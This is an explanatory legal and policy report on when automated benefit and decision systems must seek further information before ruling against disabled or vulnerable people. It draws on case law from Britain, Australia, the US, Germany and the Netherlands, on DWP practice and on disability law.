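# When automated systems must seek more information before deciding about disabled and vulnerable people

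## What is a duty to seek further information, and who owes it?

Public authorities, insurers, lenders and employers use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, medical treatment, a loan or a job. If the facts such an organisation holds are too few or too doubtful to decide on, a duty to seek further information requires it to find out more before it decides against someone. Lawyers call the general form of this duty the duty of inquiry, which also binds human officials and predates computers. The duty matters most to people whose illness or disability makes them unlikely to reply when an authority writes to them. A program that checks only whether a form arrived by the deadline will treat a missing reply as an answer unless someone designs it to do otherwise.

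### Systems, decisions and vulnerable people

An automated decision system is software that uses fixed rules or a statistical model to make, or largely settle, a decision about a person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers a wider range of software, from programs that calculate a payment using a statutory formula to those that make predictions using machine learning. It also covers programs that only recommend a decision or gather facts for it by matching data.

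Canada's federal rules have a different scope. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover any system that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, even one that only gives an officer a summary. They exclude systems that apply straightforward criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. A program that stops a payment when a form is late might fall outside the rules, even though deciding whether the person had a good reason for being late takes judgement. It is therefore safer to include systems that apply fixed rules.

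Some systems are borderline cases under this definition. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits, is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. DWP says its staff take every decision on the selected claims, so the model does not decide any claim by itself. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error. But claimants under review have to answer questions, and those who cannot are worse off for being selected.

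An adverse decision refuses, stops or reduces something that a person needs or claims. The Ombudsman advises that decisions with seriously harmful effects need more scrutiny than those with short-term effects that an agency can easily reverse, and that the more harmful decisions also need an advance plan for repairing errors. A stopped benefit is hard to place on that scale, because the authority can pay the arrears later but cannot undo an eviction or a relapse that happened in the meantime.

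A vulnerable person is someone whose disability, illness or circumstances make it harder to take part in the process, or make a wrong decision more harmful. The charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) describes narrower definitions in *UC complex needs*. For Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), an older British benefit for people whose health limits their work, vulnerability meant a mental health condition, a learning difficulty or a condition affecting cognition. For Universal Credit, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) looks instead for "complex needs", which people move in and out of. The benefit's design can cause these needs, as when a claimant lacks IT skills. CPAG adds that DWP staff repeatedly failed to spot vulnerable ESA claimants even with the simpler definition.

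The wider wording, given in CPAG's *DWP definition*, covers anyone who has complex needs or requires extra support to use DWP's services. In the letter *Safeguarding vulnerable claimants*, Abrahams (2025), chair of the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee, asked the minister whether this was a "description" or a "definition", because DWP had used both words. The distinction matters because a programmer needs a trigger, meaning a fact or score that obliges the system to do something other than decide at once, and a loose description does not supply one.

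### Four things to do instead of deciding

Mr A, an invented claimant, has a severe mental illness and lives on a benefit that the authority reviews from time to time. The authority posted him a review form, the deadline has passed, and the form has not come back. His file contains an old request to be phoned rather than written to. Unless something prevents it, the authority's software will stop his payment.

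Real people have been in much the same position. Benefits and Work's *Vulnerable ESA to UC claimants facing homelessness as DWP safeguarding fails* includes two cases that welfare advisers described to MPs. In one, DWP stopped the claim of a person with schizophrenia. In the other, a 62-year-old man who had had a brain injury and a stroke could not manage the move to Universal Credit, and his old benefits stopped in July 2025. DWP had offered him no reasonable adjustments, which are changes that remove a disadvantage for disabled people.

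Advisers naturally choose their worst cases, but some figures are also available. Polish Express' *Tysiące niepełnosprawnych osób straciło świadczenia z powodu błędów* (August 2026) reports figures that the Disability News Service obtained under freedom of information law. While moving people onto Universal Credit, DWP closed the cases of 1,640 people who had previously received only ESA, on the ground that they had not engaged. Of these, 1,080 had asked for reasonable adjustments, and 900 had qualified for a scheme of extra support. The figures don't show how many of the 1,080 got the adjustment they asked for, or how many closures began with software rather than a member of staff.

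There are four things a system can do about Mr A other than stop his money.

It can run an own-records check, which searches data that the authority already holds, or can obtain from elsewhere, before anyone contacts the person. In Mr A's case, the check would find the phone request and a likely explanation for the missing form, which was sent by the one route he had asked the authority to avoid. Under DWP's *Complex needs overview*, staff should record the support a claimant needs so that it is "available every time the claimant needs it". Making sure the record is used is harder. DWP's *Advanced Customer Support* summarises lessons from 47 internal reviews of serious cases, many involving death or grave harm, that the department completed in 2022–23. In one, a claimant's reasons for missing an appointment never reached the person deciding the claim. In another, staff closed a claim over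 a missed appointment without making the appropriate checks. These reviews look at how staff followed procedure, and only in grave cases, so they give no error rate for software, but a careless designer could easily build the same omissions into a program. Even a search that explained Mr A's silence might not show whether he qualifies for the benefit today.

It can ask either the person or a third party, such as a doctor. How it asks matters as much as what it asks. One of the DWP reviews concerned a Universal Credit claimant who had difficulty getting into the online journal, yet the department kept messaging them there. For Mr A, asking means phoning him so that he can answer aloud, because posting a second copy of the form would repeat the mistake. The form may itself be part of the problem. Benefits and Work's *One in seven UC migration claimants losing out* reports that a coroner warned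 DWP that its long forms "can be overwhelming for someone with a mental health illness". If Mr A does not pick up, his doctor may be able to confirm that he is still ill, provided his consent or the law allows it.

The authority can hold, which means keeping the person's present position, such as continued payment, while someone looks for the facts. Authorities sometimes do this for whole groups. After a cyber-attack took down its online services, DWP announced that it would not sanction people who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack. It also postponed its deadline for moving people off ESA and housing benefit from the end of March 2026 to the end of the summer, to help "hard-to-reach customers" and others with serious barriers to claiming, according to Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants*.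 A hold for Mr A alone is harder to arrange, because the obstacle is in his own life and someone has to notice it. If he turns out not to qualify, the authority will have paid out money it did not owe, and may try to recover the money from him.

The system can also escalate the case to a human who has power to decide it differently. In Australia, a statistical tool sorts unemployed people by their risk of staying out of work, and special barriers to employment can trigger a health professional to step in. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, criticises this for happening only in exceptional circumstances rather than routinely. For Mr A, escalation would mean that an official sees the unanswered calls alongside the diagnosis and can send someone to his door. In one of the DWP reviews, staff had not used the available escalation processes, and the department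 afterwards agreed to remind them to consider a welfare check when a vulnerable person repeatedly fails to respond.

An authority could combine the four responses by placing the hold on the day the deadline passes, running the search within minutes, phoning that week, and bringing in an official only if the calls fail. How much effort Mr A's case deserves depends on how likely an error is and how badly it would hurt him. Decision theory can make this calculation fairly exact.

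### Why the organisation owes the duty

The authority owes the duty to check, not the software, which has no legal personality and faces no consequences. The authority chose the deadline, wrote or bought the rule, keeps the file with the phone request in it, and employs the people who could ring Mr A.

The law on benefits follows the same logic. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* (1998), a computer may make a decision that falls to the British Secretary of State, but it has to be "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", the officer being one who acts under the Secretary of State's authority. An article in Counsel, the barristers' magazine, reads this as presuming human responsibility, and argues that fully automated decisions with little oversight may therefore breach the statute. The article cites no judgment that accepts the argument. The stakes are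 large, though. The same article quotes a minister's statement in 2025 that DWP's automations, 58 in all and 38 of them then active, had handled 44.46 million claims. (That is a broad category, and many of the 58 may decide nothing.)

Australian law has a similar provision, which Services Australia, the benefits agency, lists under the title "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal laws, a statute that authorises automated decisions must name someone with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or an agency head. The statute usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own.

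An authority also cannot pass the duty to a supplier. According to the Ombudsman's guide, an agency that hires an outside provider must still manage the risks. But a contract can make the duty very hard to carry out. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) describes a British council that bought a system for rating the fraud risk of benefit claims and could not learn why it rated one person high and another low, because the supplier treated that as confidential. A council in that position cannot tell which missing fact to look for.

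The law is less settled outside social security. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that basic questions remain open, such as whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system for a particular function at all (SCL, *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*). The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) includes automated decisions in the public sector among the 20 projects under way in April 2026.

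A duty to seek information covers only the facts behind one decision, so it is narrower than a duty to safeguard, which would make an authority answerable for a person's wellbeing more generally. DWP had no statutory duty to safeguard when MPs opened their inquiry in 2023, according to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding vulnerable claimants*. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute called for one in *Money and Mental Health's submission to the Work and Pensions Committee's inquiry* (2023). The committee also called for one, and its chair told the Commons in May 2025 that DWP had received ten coroners' reports since 2010 on preventing further deaths of benefit claimants (Parallel Parliament, *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants Debate*, 2025).

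### Before the decision and after it

Most legal systems let people challenge a benefit decision after an official or a program has made it. One option is to let the system decide quickly and rely on tribunals to correct the mistakes. Appeals have the advantages that an independent judge hears the case and the authority spends time only on disputed decisions.

To appeal against the decision, Mr A would have to open a letter, understand it, gather evidence and act before a deadline, all after his income had stopped. If his illness kept him from returning the form, it will probably keep him from appealing too. An authority that measures its accuracy by counting appeals will then count his case as correctly decided.

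Australia's Robodebt scheme gives some idea of the size of the gap. The scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment when the result did not match the earnings they had reported. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, external tribunals corrected only one in 2,000 of the errors, and only for people with the resources to pursue them. Court challenges and class actions eventually stopped the scheme, and the government had to repay more than $721 million, by Dent's account. A later remedy can therefore reach people who never appealed, provided that somebody else sues and the claimants can wait. Many Robodebt claimants suffered serious hardship in the meantime, and the whole burden of correcting the record fell on them.

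The same Australian chapter describes a Swedish student welfare programme that handled income discrepancies differently. Case officers explained the discrepancy to the student and offered an immediate chance to correct it. The student could do this by answering a question, without starting a legal process.

The duty to seek more information before a decision has drawbacks. Every extra question burdens someone, including the many people whose claims were right all along, and delay can also do harm. A new claimant with no income stays without one while the decision is on hold, whereas waiting protects Mr A because he already receives his benefit.

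### Wrong rules and missing facts

An automated system can make a bad decision because it lacks a fact that would have changed the result, or because it applies a rule that does not match the law. Seeking more information fixes only the first fault. A rough test is to ask whether the system would have decided correctly if it had held everything on file and everything the person could have told it. If it would still have decided wrongly, the rule is at fault, and the authority has to fix the program and review every case that went through it.

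The main problem with Robodebt was a wrong rule, because averaging income doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight. Asking for the real figures would still have exposed the error. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on another Australian failure, in which a system automatically cancelled job seekers' income support without anyone considering their circumstances. *Automation*, a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute, is subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

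Cases like that blur the line, because the error in the rule was that it left no room for a fact. OPC lists "deciding whether a person has made reasonable efforts" among the judgements that need legal advice before an agency automates them, and warns that a program which applies fixed criteria inflexibly may exclude a discretion that Parliament intended. Suppose the law excuses a late form where there is good reason, but the authority's program only compares two dates. If the authority phoned Mr A, the program could not use his answer, and the authority would have to change the program before the call could help him.

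## What must a public authority find out before it decides?

Judges developed the duty of inquiry in cases about ministers and officials, and some countries have put it in a statute. The rules vary widely in how much inquiry they require. English courts intervene only when a failure to inquire was irrational, whereas US law on veterans' benefits lists particular records that officials must obtain. These rules all apply whether an official or a program processes the file, so they set a minimum for automated decision systems too.

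### Reasonable steps in English law

The leading English case, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC* (decided 1976, reported 1977), was about grammar schools. In May 1976 voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a Conservative council that wanted to keep grammar schools its Labour predecessor had planned to abolish. The Secretary of State for Education ordered the council to carry out the old plan, which he could lawfully do only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said the issue was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Teaching unions were threatening not to help select pupils for 240 grammar school places, and the minister had not asked the right question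 because he never considered whether head teachers would still refuse to help if he let the council's plan go ahead.

Software can go wrong at either stage. If a program only compares two dates when the law also allows for good reasons, the authority has asked the wrong question. If the program does check for reasons but looks only at the form, the authority may not have taken reasonable steps.

Later judges have kept the duty narrow. In *Balajigari and Ors v SSHD* (2019), a group of immigration cases, the Court of Appeal adopted six principles from an earlier High Court ruling. An authority need only take reasonable steps to inform itself, and it decides how to inquire and how thoroughly. A court may intervene only if no reasonable authority with the same material could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further questions would have been sensible. Lawyers call this high bar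 "Wednesbury" unreasonableness, after a 1940s case. The duty exists to help the authority reach a rational conclusion, so it is separate from the duty to treat the applicant fairly. The wider the authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has all the relevant material.

On the facts of *Balajigari*, the duty to inquire required very little. The Home Office had refused migrants permission to stay because they had reported different earnings to it and to HMRC, the tax authority, which it took as a sign of dishonesty. Their lawyers argued that the Home Office should first have used its power to ask HMRC how it had treated the errors. The court disagreed, because an applicant would know whether HMRC had imposed a penalty and could tell the Home Office. But fairness did require the Home Office to warn applicants that it was minded to refuse and give them a chance to reply.

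That is probably better for most applicants than a search of tax records, because they learn what the suspicion is, but Mr A would just get another letter.

Claimants do sometimes win. Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce (2023), in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, collected successful cases from fields as far apart as tax and homelessness. In one, Birmingham council tried to buy a woman's property compulsorily without inspecting the inside or demanding documents about who occupied it, and the court held that no rational authority could have thought it knew enough. Another, from 2018, is closer to Mr A's position. Officials had rejected a man's claim to be a victim of trafficking, although an arresting officer's account and a later police email were inconsistent. On those facts, the court held that the officials needed more information, and that if they could get no further because the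 man was absent, they should have suspended the investigation.

The duty can also work against the individual. In *Judicial Review Update*, Sharland lists a 2018 case in which the High Court found that the Parole Board had acted irrationally by not inquiring further. The extra facts in that case might have kept a prisoner in jail.

Tomlinson and his co-authors argue that the same test applies when an authority chooses what data to collect. In 2021 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants complained that the Home Office had not gathered enough data when it set a cut-off date for certain immigration applications. The judge refused to let the claim go ahead, but she and the Home Office both accepted that a duty of inquiry applied and that the test was rationality. So if an authority buys software with no field for requesting a phone call, someone could in principle challenge that omission,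 though the challenge would probably fail.

### Benefit claims as a shared search

British benefit claimants have more to rely on because of the House of Lords' decision in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004). Thomas Kerr, who was on housing benefit, took responsibility for the funeral of a brother he had not been in touch with for more than 20 years, and asked the Northern Ireland department for a funeral payment. The rules excluded him if another sibling who had been equally close to the dead man either was not on a qualifying benefit or had more capital than he did. Kerr had another brother and a sister somewhere in the Belfast area, but knew nothing about their finances. The department refused the payment, and a tribunal upheld the refusal because it considered that Kerr had to prove his siblings' circumstances.

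With a sibling's full name and date of birth, the department could have traced a national insurance number and seen for itself whether it was paying that person benefits. But it never asked Kerr for the dates of birth, and the claim form had no question about them.

In Kerr, Lady Hale called benefit claims "a co-operative process of investigation". The department knows which facts matter, so it has to ask for them, and the claimant answers as best he can. If only the department has access to the information, it must take the steps needed to trace it. If a fact is still missing, the decision should generally go against whichever side failed to do what it reasonably could to find it. In this case that was the department, so Kerr received the payment.

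When both sides had done their part and a fact was still unknown, Lady Hale and Lord Hope looked at the wording of the rule. The claimant loses if the missing fact belongs to a basic condition of entitlement, and the department loses if it belongs to an exception. The rule about Kerr's siblings was an exception. This is a slightly arbitrary way to decide who pays for a funeral, because it depends on how the regulation was drafted. Lord Hope contrasted this approach with the British war pension rules of 1943, which put no burden of proof on claimants and gave them the benefit of any reasonable doubt.

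The part of *Kerr* most relevant to software is the question missing from the claim form. An official who noticed the gap could have phoned to ask, but a program built around the same form would have refused every claimant with estranged siblings.

Practice has not always followed the judgment. DWP uses the Work Capability Assessment to decide how far illness limits a claimant's ability to work. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes 2019 guidance that required assessors to justify asking for further medical evidence, but not to justify failing to ask. An independent reviewer had recommended that decision-makers justify *not* asking. Claimants with mental health conditions may not realise that DWP won't automatically contact the professionals they name on the questionnaire, and DWP tells claimants not to supply medical evidence they don't already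 have. A designer who copied those instructions into a program would make it decide on limited evidence by default.

Two recent High Court cases concern something close to an automated decision made without any inquiry. DWP may pay the housing part of Universal Credit straight to the landlord if this appears necessary to protect the claimant. Its guidance treats addiction, learning difficulties and serious arrears as strong reasons for doing so. Under older internal guidance, approved social landlords could request the arrangement and have it granted "without further investigation". DWP told the tenant afterwards, and the tenant could then ask for a reconsideration. Nearly Legal's *No deductions without prior warning* (2025) reports that this could take about 50 days or more. In the first case, *Roberts* (2025), the judge held that DWP had to tell the tenant about the request and give them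 a chance to respond before it changed anything.

Debbie Shakoor argued the second case herself. She told DWP at once that she had no rent arrears, and a member of staff on the phone said they could see none, though she did have a disputed court debt to the council that was now her landlord. DWP kept paying the council. In *Shakoor v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the High Court declared the original decision unlawful. The judge found that DWP had applied an almost automatic process and had never considered, as the regulation requires, whether the arrangement was necessary to protect her. Shakoor had relied on the Tameside duty, but DWP had already conceded that it gave no proper reasons and didn't ask for her views, so the ruling is weak authority on how much a public body must investigate.

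DWP revised its guidance in December 2025. Claimants now get 14 days to object and send evidence, which isn't long for the people this arrangement is meant to protect. A member of staff makes the decision.

### An obvious question about a critical fact

Australian courts are, if anything, more cautious. A Bangladeshi man known as SZIAI applied for protection as a convert to the Ahmadi branch of Islam and produced certificates of his work for the community. The Refugee Review Tribunal sent copies to an Ahmadi association and received a letter in which the movement's head in Bangladesh said they were forged. When the tribunal invited his solicitors to comment, they replied that he was an Ahmadi but had no other way to prove it. A Federal Court judge thought the tribunal should also have contacted the people who signed the certificates.

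The High Court of Australia reversed that ruling in *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZIAI and Anor* (2009). The judges accepted that a tribunal might, in some circumstances, fail to do its job if it omitted "an obvious inquiry about a critical fact, the existence of which is easily ascertained". But nothing suggested that writing to the signatories would have produced a useful answer, and SZIAI had offered only a denial. Smyth (2010), in *Inquisitorial Adjudication*, found that the lower courts were then unsure of the duty's status.

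Even if it is uncertain, the High Court's phrase is a reasonable checklist for a software designer. Mr A's phone request is obvious and easily ascertained, but a court might doubt that it is critical, because it doesn't settle his entitlement.

An Australian court that finds a legal error this serious normally sends the case back for a new decision, which may turn out the same. In *Pillay v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2026), a visa case in which failure to inquire was one of four arguments, the Federal Court of Australia quashed the tribunal's decision and ordered a new one from different members.

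### The American duty to build the record

In US disability benefit cases, the duty to gather information falls on the administrative law judge, a Social Security Administration official who hears cases after the agency has rejected a claim. Claimants have to prove that they are disabled. If they show that they can't do their old work, the agency has to show that enough other jobs exist for someone with their limitations. Throughout, the judge has a duty to develop "a full and fair record", as the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, put it in *Bertaud v. O'Malley* (2023).

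The duty is heavier when the claimant has no lawyer. The judge must then "scrupulously and conscientiously probe into, inquire of, and explore for all the relevant facts". In practice this means asking detailed questions, ordering extra examinations and contacting the claimant's doctors.

*Spencer B. v. Bisignano*, which the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decided in June 2025, is a good example of a breach. Spencer B. had schizophrenia and depression and did not have a lawyer. His mother told the hearing that his psychiatrist thought he couldn't work, because he could not stay in one place for more than 10 or 15 minutes and needed constant redirection. She asked whether they should get a letter from the psychiatrist, and the administrative law judge agreed that it would be helpful. The judge obtained the treatment notes but never requested the letter. In his decision,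 he dismissed the mother's account as vague and noted that the file contained no opinion from the psychiatrist.

The court sent the case back because it was not enough to tell an unrepresented man that he could submit a report if he wanted to. The agency objected that no one could know whether the psychiatrist would have supported the claim, but the court replied that the judge knew the opinion existed and knew it was missing from his evidence. The court was less demanding about the right to a lawyer. It held that Spencer B. had validly given up that right, largely because the agency had posted him a two-page pamphlet and he had signed for the packet.

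Wael Mahmoud, who had post-traumatic stress disorder and prostate cancer and had once worked as an interpreter for US troops, also had no lawyer, but he had less success arguing that evidence was missing. In *Mahmoud v. King*, also from 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin rejected his complaints about missing treatment records, the absence of opinions from his own doctors and the failure to go back to a psychologist whose report was vague. His file ran to more than 2,700 pages, he could not name a record that would have changed the result, and courts generally defer to the agency on how much evidence to gather. He still won a new hearing, because the administrative law judge had asked an expert only two questions about the jobs he could supposedly do and had not established where the expert's job numbers came from.

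The two cases differed in whether anyone could point to a particular missing item. Spencer B.'s judge knew what was missing and who had it. A simple program can detect gaps like that, for example when a file names a treating doctor but contains nothing from them. It is much harder for a court or a program to know that a file is missing something nobody has mentioned.

The American duty also applies late in the process. Spencer B. applied in April 2020, and the agency refused him twice before he saw a judge. More than five years after applying, he had won the right to have the agency reconsider his claim. Anyone who gave up after the first refusal never reached a judge who could ask questions on their behalf.

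Congress did more for veterans, and earlier in the process. Under section 5103A of title 38 of the US Code, the Department of Veterans Affairs must make reasonable efforts to help claimants obtain the evidence they need. If a federal agency holds the records, the department must keep trying until it gets them or is reasonably certain that they don't exist or that further attempts would be futile. For private records, such as a family doctor's notes, it normally has to ask at least twice. If it can't get some records, it must tell the claimant which ones and what it tried. It must arrange a medical examination when there is evidence of a current disability or recurring symptoms that may be linked to military service, but not enough medical evidence to decide the claim. It can stop helping when there is no reasonable possibility that more help would make a difference.

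Another section of the same title gives the veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is about evenly balanced, similar to the war pension rule Lord Hope mentioned. The courts still consider whether a breach did any harm, and since *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) the veteran has had to show that it did.

A programmer could turn much of section 5103A into code, including its rules on who holds the records, how many requests to make, when to stop, and what to tell the veteran. The "reasonable steps" standard is less definite. Following section 5103A delays decisions for veterans waiting for a first award.

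### Statutory duties in Germany and the Netherlands

German law applies the duty to social benefits generally. Under section 20 of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X), the authority must investigate the facts on its own initiative. It decides the type and number of inquiries to make, and it is not limited to what the parties say or offer as evidence. It must consider everything significant in the individual case, including whatever helps the claimant. Germany's rules on fully automated decisions add a specific safeguard.

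If a German authority has not investigated enough, the social court usually establishes the facts itself, because it has its own duty to investigate. It can send the case back to the authority only in limited circumstances. If nobody can establish a fact, that generally counts against the side that relies on it. That side is the claimant on a new claim, and usually the authority when it withdraws an award.

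Article 3:2 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Awb) requires an authority preparing a decision to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts and of the interests it has to weigh. Applicants must supply the information they can reasonably obtain, but when a municipality withdraws social assistance, the courts expect it to establish the facts that justify the withdrawal. A court can annul a poorly prepared decision or give the authority a chance to repair it.

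That ought to favour Mr A, since the authority is trying to take away something he already has. But both countries let authorities act on a person's failure to cooperate, so he could still lose his payment if he doesn't return a form.

| Legal system | What sets off the duty | Who bears the burden of proof | What a court does on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, general (Tameside) | Any public decision that depends on facts | The challenger must show that no reasonable authority would have thought it knew enough | Quashes the decision or declares it unlawful |
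| UK, benefits (Kerr) | A claim for benefit | No formal burden; a gap counts against the side that did too little, and then the wording of the rule settles it | In Kerr, left the claimant with his payment |
| Australia (SZIAI) | An obvious inquiry about a critical, easily ascertained fact | No formal burden before most tribunals, but the challenger must show legal error in court | Quashes the decision and orders a new one |
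| US, Social Security disability | A hearing; the duty is heavier if the claimant has no lawyer | Claimant on disability; agency on the existence of other work | Sends the case back if the omission mattered |
| US, veterans | A substantially complete claim | Claimant must support the claim, but wins if the evidence is evenly balanced | Sends the case back unless the error was harmless |
| Germany (section 20 SGB X) | Any benefit proceeding | Usually the side that relies on the fact | Investigates for itself; sometimes sends the case back |
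| Netherlands (article 3:2 Awb) | The preparation of any decision | Applicant on a new claim; authority when it withdraws an award | Annuls the decision or lets the authority repair it |

### Does vulnerability raise the standard?

None of these systems has a general rule that an authority must investigate more thoroughly when the person is vulnerable. The American heightened duty comes nearest, but it applies when the person has no lawyer. Disability can still change what the duty requires, as in the Second Circuit's *Jackson v. Berryhill* (2017). Christina Jackson had no lawyer, and her school records and her psychiatrist's notes both suggested cognitive problems. The administrative law judge took "rule out" in the notes to mean that doctors had excluded certain diagnoses, when it meant that they still had to test for them, and she inquired no further. The appeals court held that she should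 have obtained an objective assessment, such as the IQ test Jackson herself had suggested would help. The judge needed to establish Jackson's impairment, which presumably also made it harder for Jackson to prove it alone.

In Australia, even an express request may not oblige a tribunal to seek more information. In *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZGUR* (2011), a refugee applicant's agent had asked the tribunal to arrange an independent mental health assessment if one was required. Two High Court judges held that the tribunal's power to order a medical examination did not oblige it to consider using that power, according to Lamppost Blog (2011). They left open the possibility that a tribunal must make an obvious inquiry of the kind described in *SZIAI*.

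English law treats a person's vulnerability as one of the circumstances of a decision. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that courts apply the rationality test more or less strictly depending on those circumstances, so a known illness and a severe consequence should both count. Facts that officials don't know may not count at all. DWP staff had been unaware that Errol Graham was acutely ill, and the High Court rejected a claim that the department had breached its duty to him, Local Government Lawyer reported.

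*Kerr* offers a better approach, at least for benefits. Claimants only have to answer to the best of their ability. Someone who can't open letters can do less than other claimants, so the department must do more of the shared work of finding the facts, and it loses if it fails to. This approach doesn't need a special standard for vulnerable people.

There is still a case for a fixed higher standard, because rationality review is lenient and few people in Mr A's position will ever bring a claim. Software makes the problem worse. An official who treats illness as one factor among many might notice it, but a program can't consider anything its designers left out. Somebody has to specify in advance that if a person has a known mental illness and hasn't replied, the authority must phone them before stopping their payments.

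The main objection to a fixed standard is that it would cover people who don't want the attention. Shakoor was upset at the loss of autonomy when DWP paid her rent for her, and the judge fully accepted that she could manage her own affairs. A fixed standard would also miss anyone who had never told the authority about an illness. Those are good reasons for a trigger to lead only to a phone call or a records check, without changing who controls the money. They are weak reasons not to check Mr A's file, because he has already told the authority how to reach him.

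## What does disability law add?

Under the general duty of inquiry, an authority mostly decides for itself how much it needs to know. Disability law adds a test of the process: whether a standard procedure, such as posting a form with a deadline, puts disabled people at a disadvantage, and whether the organisation should have changed it. It also gives courts a larger role. In the Upper Tribunal's *MM & Anor, R. (On the application of) v Secretary of State* (2015), a British case about sickness benefits, the judges held that a court must decide for itself whether a change would be reasonable, as the minister's barrister had accepted, and not just check that the minister's view was rational.

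Mr A could therefore complain that the authority wrote to him after he had asked for phone calls. He would not have to show that it was irrational for any official to think his file complete.

### Reasonable adjustments

In Great Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* (2010) defines a disabled person as someone whose physical or mental impairment has a substantial and long-term adverse effect on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities, and "substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. Section 29 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public or exercises a public function, which includes running a benefit. Section 20 requires them to take reasonable steps when a rule or practice, a physical feature of a building or the lack of an aid such as a sign language interpreter puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. If the problem is how the organisation gives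 information, those steps include providing it in an accessible format. Under section 21, a failure to take these steps counts as discrimination against a disabled person only if the organisation has failed in its duty to that particular person.

When an authority exercises a public function, the disadvantage can lie in the decision or in what the person goes through to get it. According to Mental Health Law Online's *R (MM) v SSWP* (2013), a report of an earlier appeal in the sickness benefits case, the Court of Appeal confirmed that an "unreasonably adverse experience" is enough to count as a disadvantage. An authority can't defend a needlessly distressing procedure just by pointing out that it reached the right result.

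The law is less clear about when seeking information counts as an adjustment. The government's lawyers cited an employment ruling, *Spence v Intype Libra*, to argue that an adjustment is a practical step that prevents or reduces a disabled person's difficulties, so an assessment alone does not qualify. Getting a doctor's report could still qualify if it spares the claimant an interview that illness makes very hard, or supplies facts they can't explain. Much of the litigation described below depended on that possibility.

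### Acting in advance or waiting for a request

The duty on British public bodies is anticipatory, meaning they owe it to disabled people as a class before any particular disabled person turns up. In *Finnigan v Chief Constable of Northumbria Police* (2013), police had searched the home of a deaf suspect without a sign language interpreter. The Court of Appeal held that the force needed a general practice for deaf people and could not comply by working out how to communicate search by search. Finnigan still lost, because the officers had managed to communicate with him and the lack of a proper practice had therefore done him no harm.

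A program that sends every form by post and cannot record a preference for another method is an obvious target for a duty of this kind. The authority knows that some claimants will have illnesses that stop them dealing with post, even if it doesn't yet know who they are.

British employers have a narrower duty. It arises when they know, or could reasonably be expected to know, that an employee has a disability, according to National Law Review's *UK Employment Appeal Tribunal Addresses Individual Liability for Failure to Make Reasonable* (2026). MPs recently proposed requiring employers to answer requests for adjustments within two weeks and to give written reasons for refusing. According to Mondaq's *What The Government's Disability At Work Response Means For Employers*, the government rejected both ideas, saying that the existing duty was adequate and that people needed to understand it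 better.

American law puts more weight on the person's request. The employment regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) describe an "informal, interactive process" in which employer and employee work out the employee's limitations and what could overcome them. The employee usually starts it by saying that they need a change for a medical reason. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these rules, advises employers to start the conversation themselves if they know about the disability and have reason to know that it is causing problems at work and preventing the employee from asking for help.

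The Seventh Circuit took a similar view in *Bultemeyer v. Fort Wayne Community Schools* (1996), about a school custodian with serious mental illness whose employer had dismissed him. The court said that an employer has to meet such an employee half-way and can't expect him to know the right legal words. But the discussion is only a means of finding a workable adjustment, so in most American courts an employee who complains that it never took place must also show that such an adjustment existed.

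A different part of the ADA covers state and local bodies, and the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration. Under these laws too, a person who wants an individual exception to a rule must usually have asked for it or had an obvious need. But these bodies must also plan ahead in some ways, for example by being able to communicate with people who are deaf or blind, so the contrast with Britain is not absolute.

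The American guidance on when an employer should raise an employee's disability without waiting to be asked does not cover benefit claimants, but its test would work well for deciding when a benefits system should seek more information. Mr A's file contains a diagnosis of severe mental illness and a missed deadline, and his illness can stop someone asking for help. A program could check for all three before stopping his payment.

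### What the UN committee expects

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats denying a reasonable accommodation (its term for an adjustment) as a form of discrimination. General Comment No. 6 (2018), from the expert committee that monitors the treaty, distinguishes this duty from accessibility. Public bodies must make their systems accessible without waiting for anyone to need it, and must provide a reasonable accommodation from the moment a particular person needs one.

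According to the committee, the organisation should identify and remove barriers in dialogue with the person concerned. An organisation that refuses a change as too burdensome has to prove that it is.

The committee says the duty applies even without a request if an organisation should have realised that someone had a disability that might call for an accommodation, whether or not anyone can prove that it knew. In the Errol Graham case, the court rejected the claim after hearing that benefits staff did not know how ill he was. Under the committee's approach, the court would also have had to consider what staff should have noticed.

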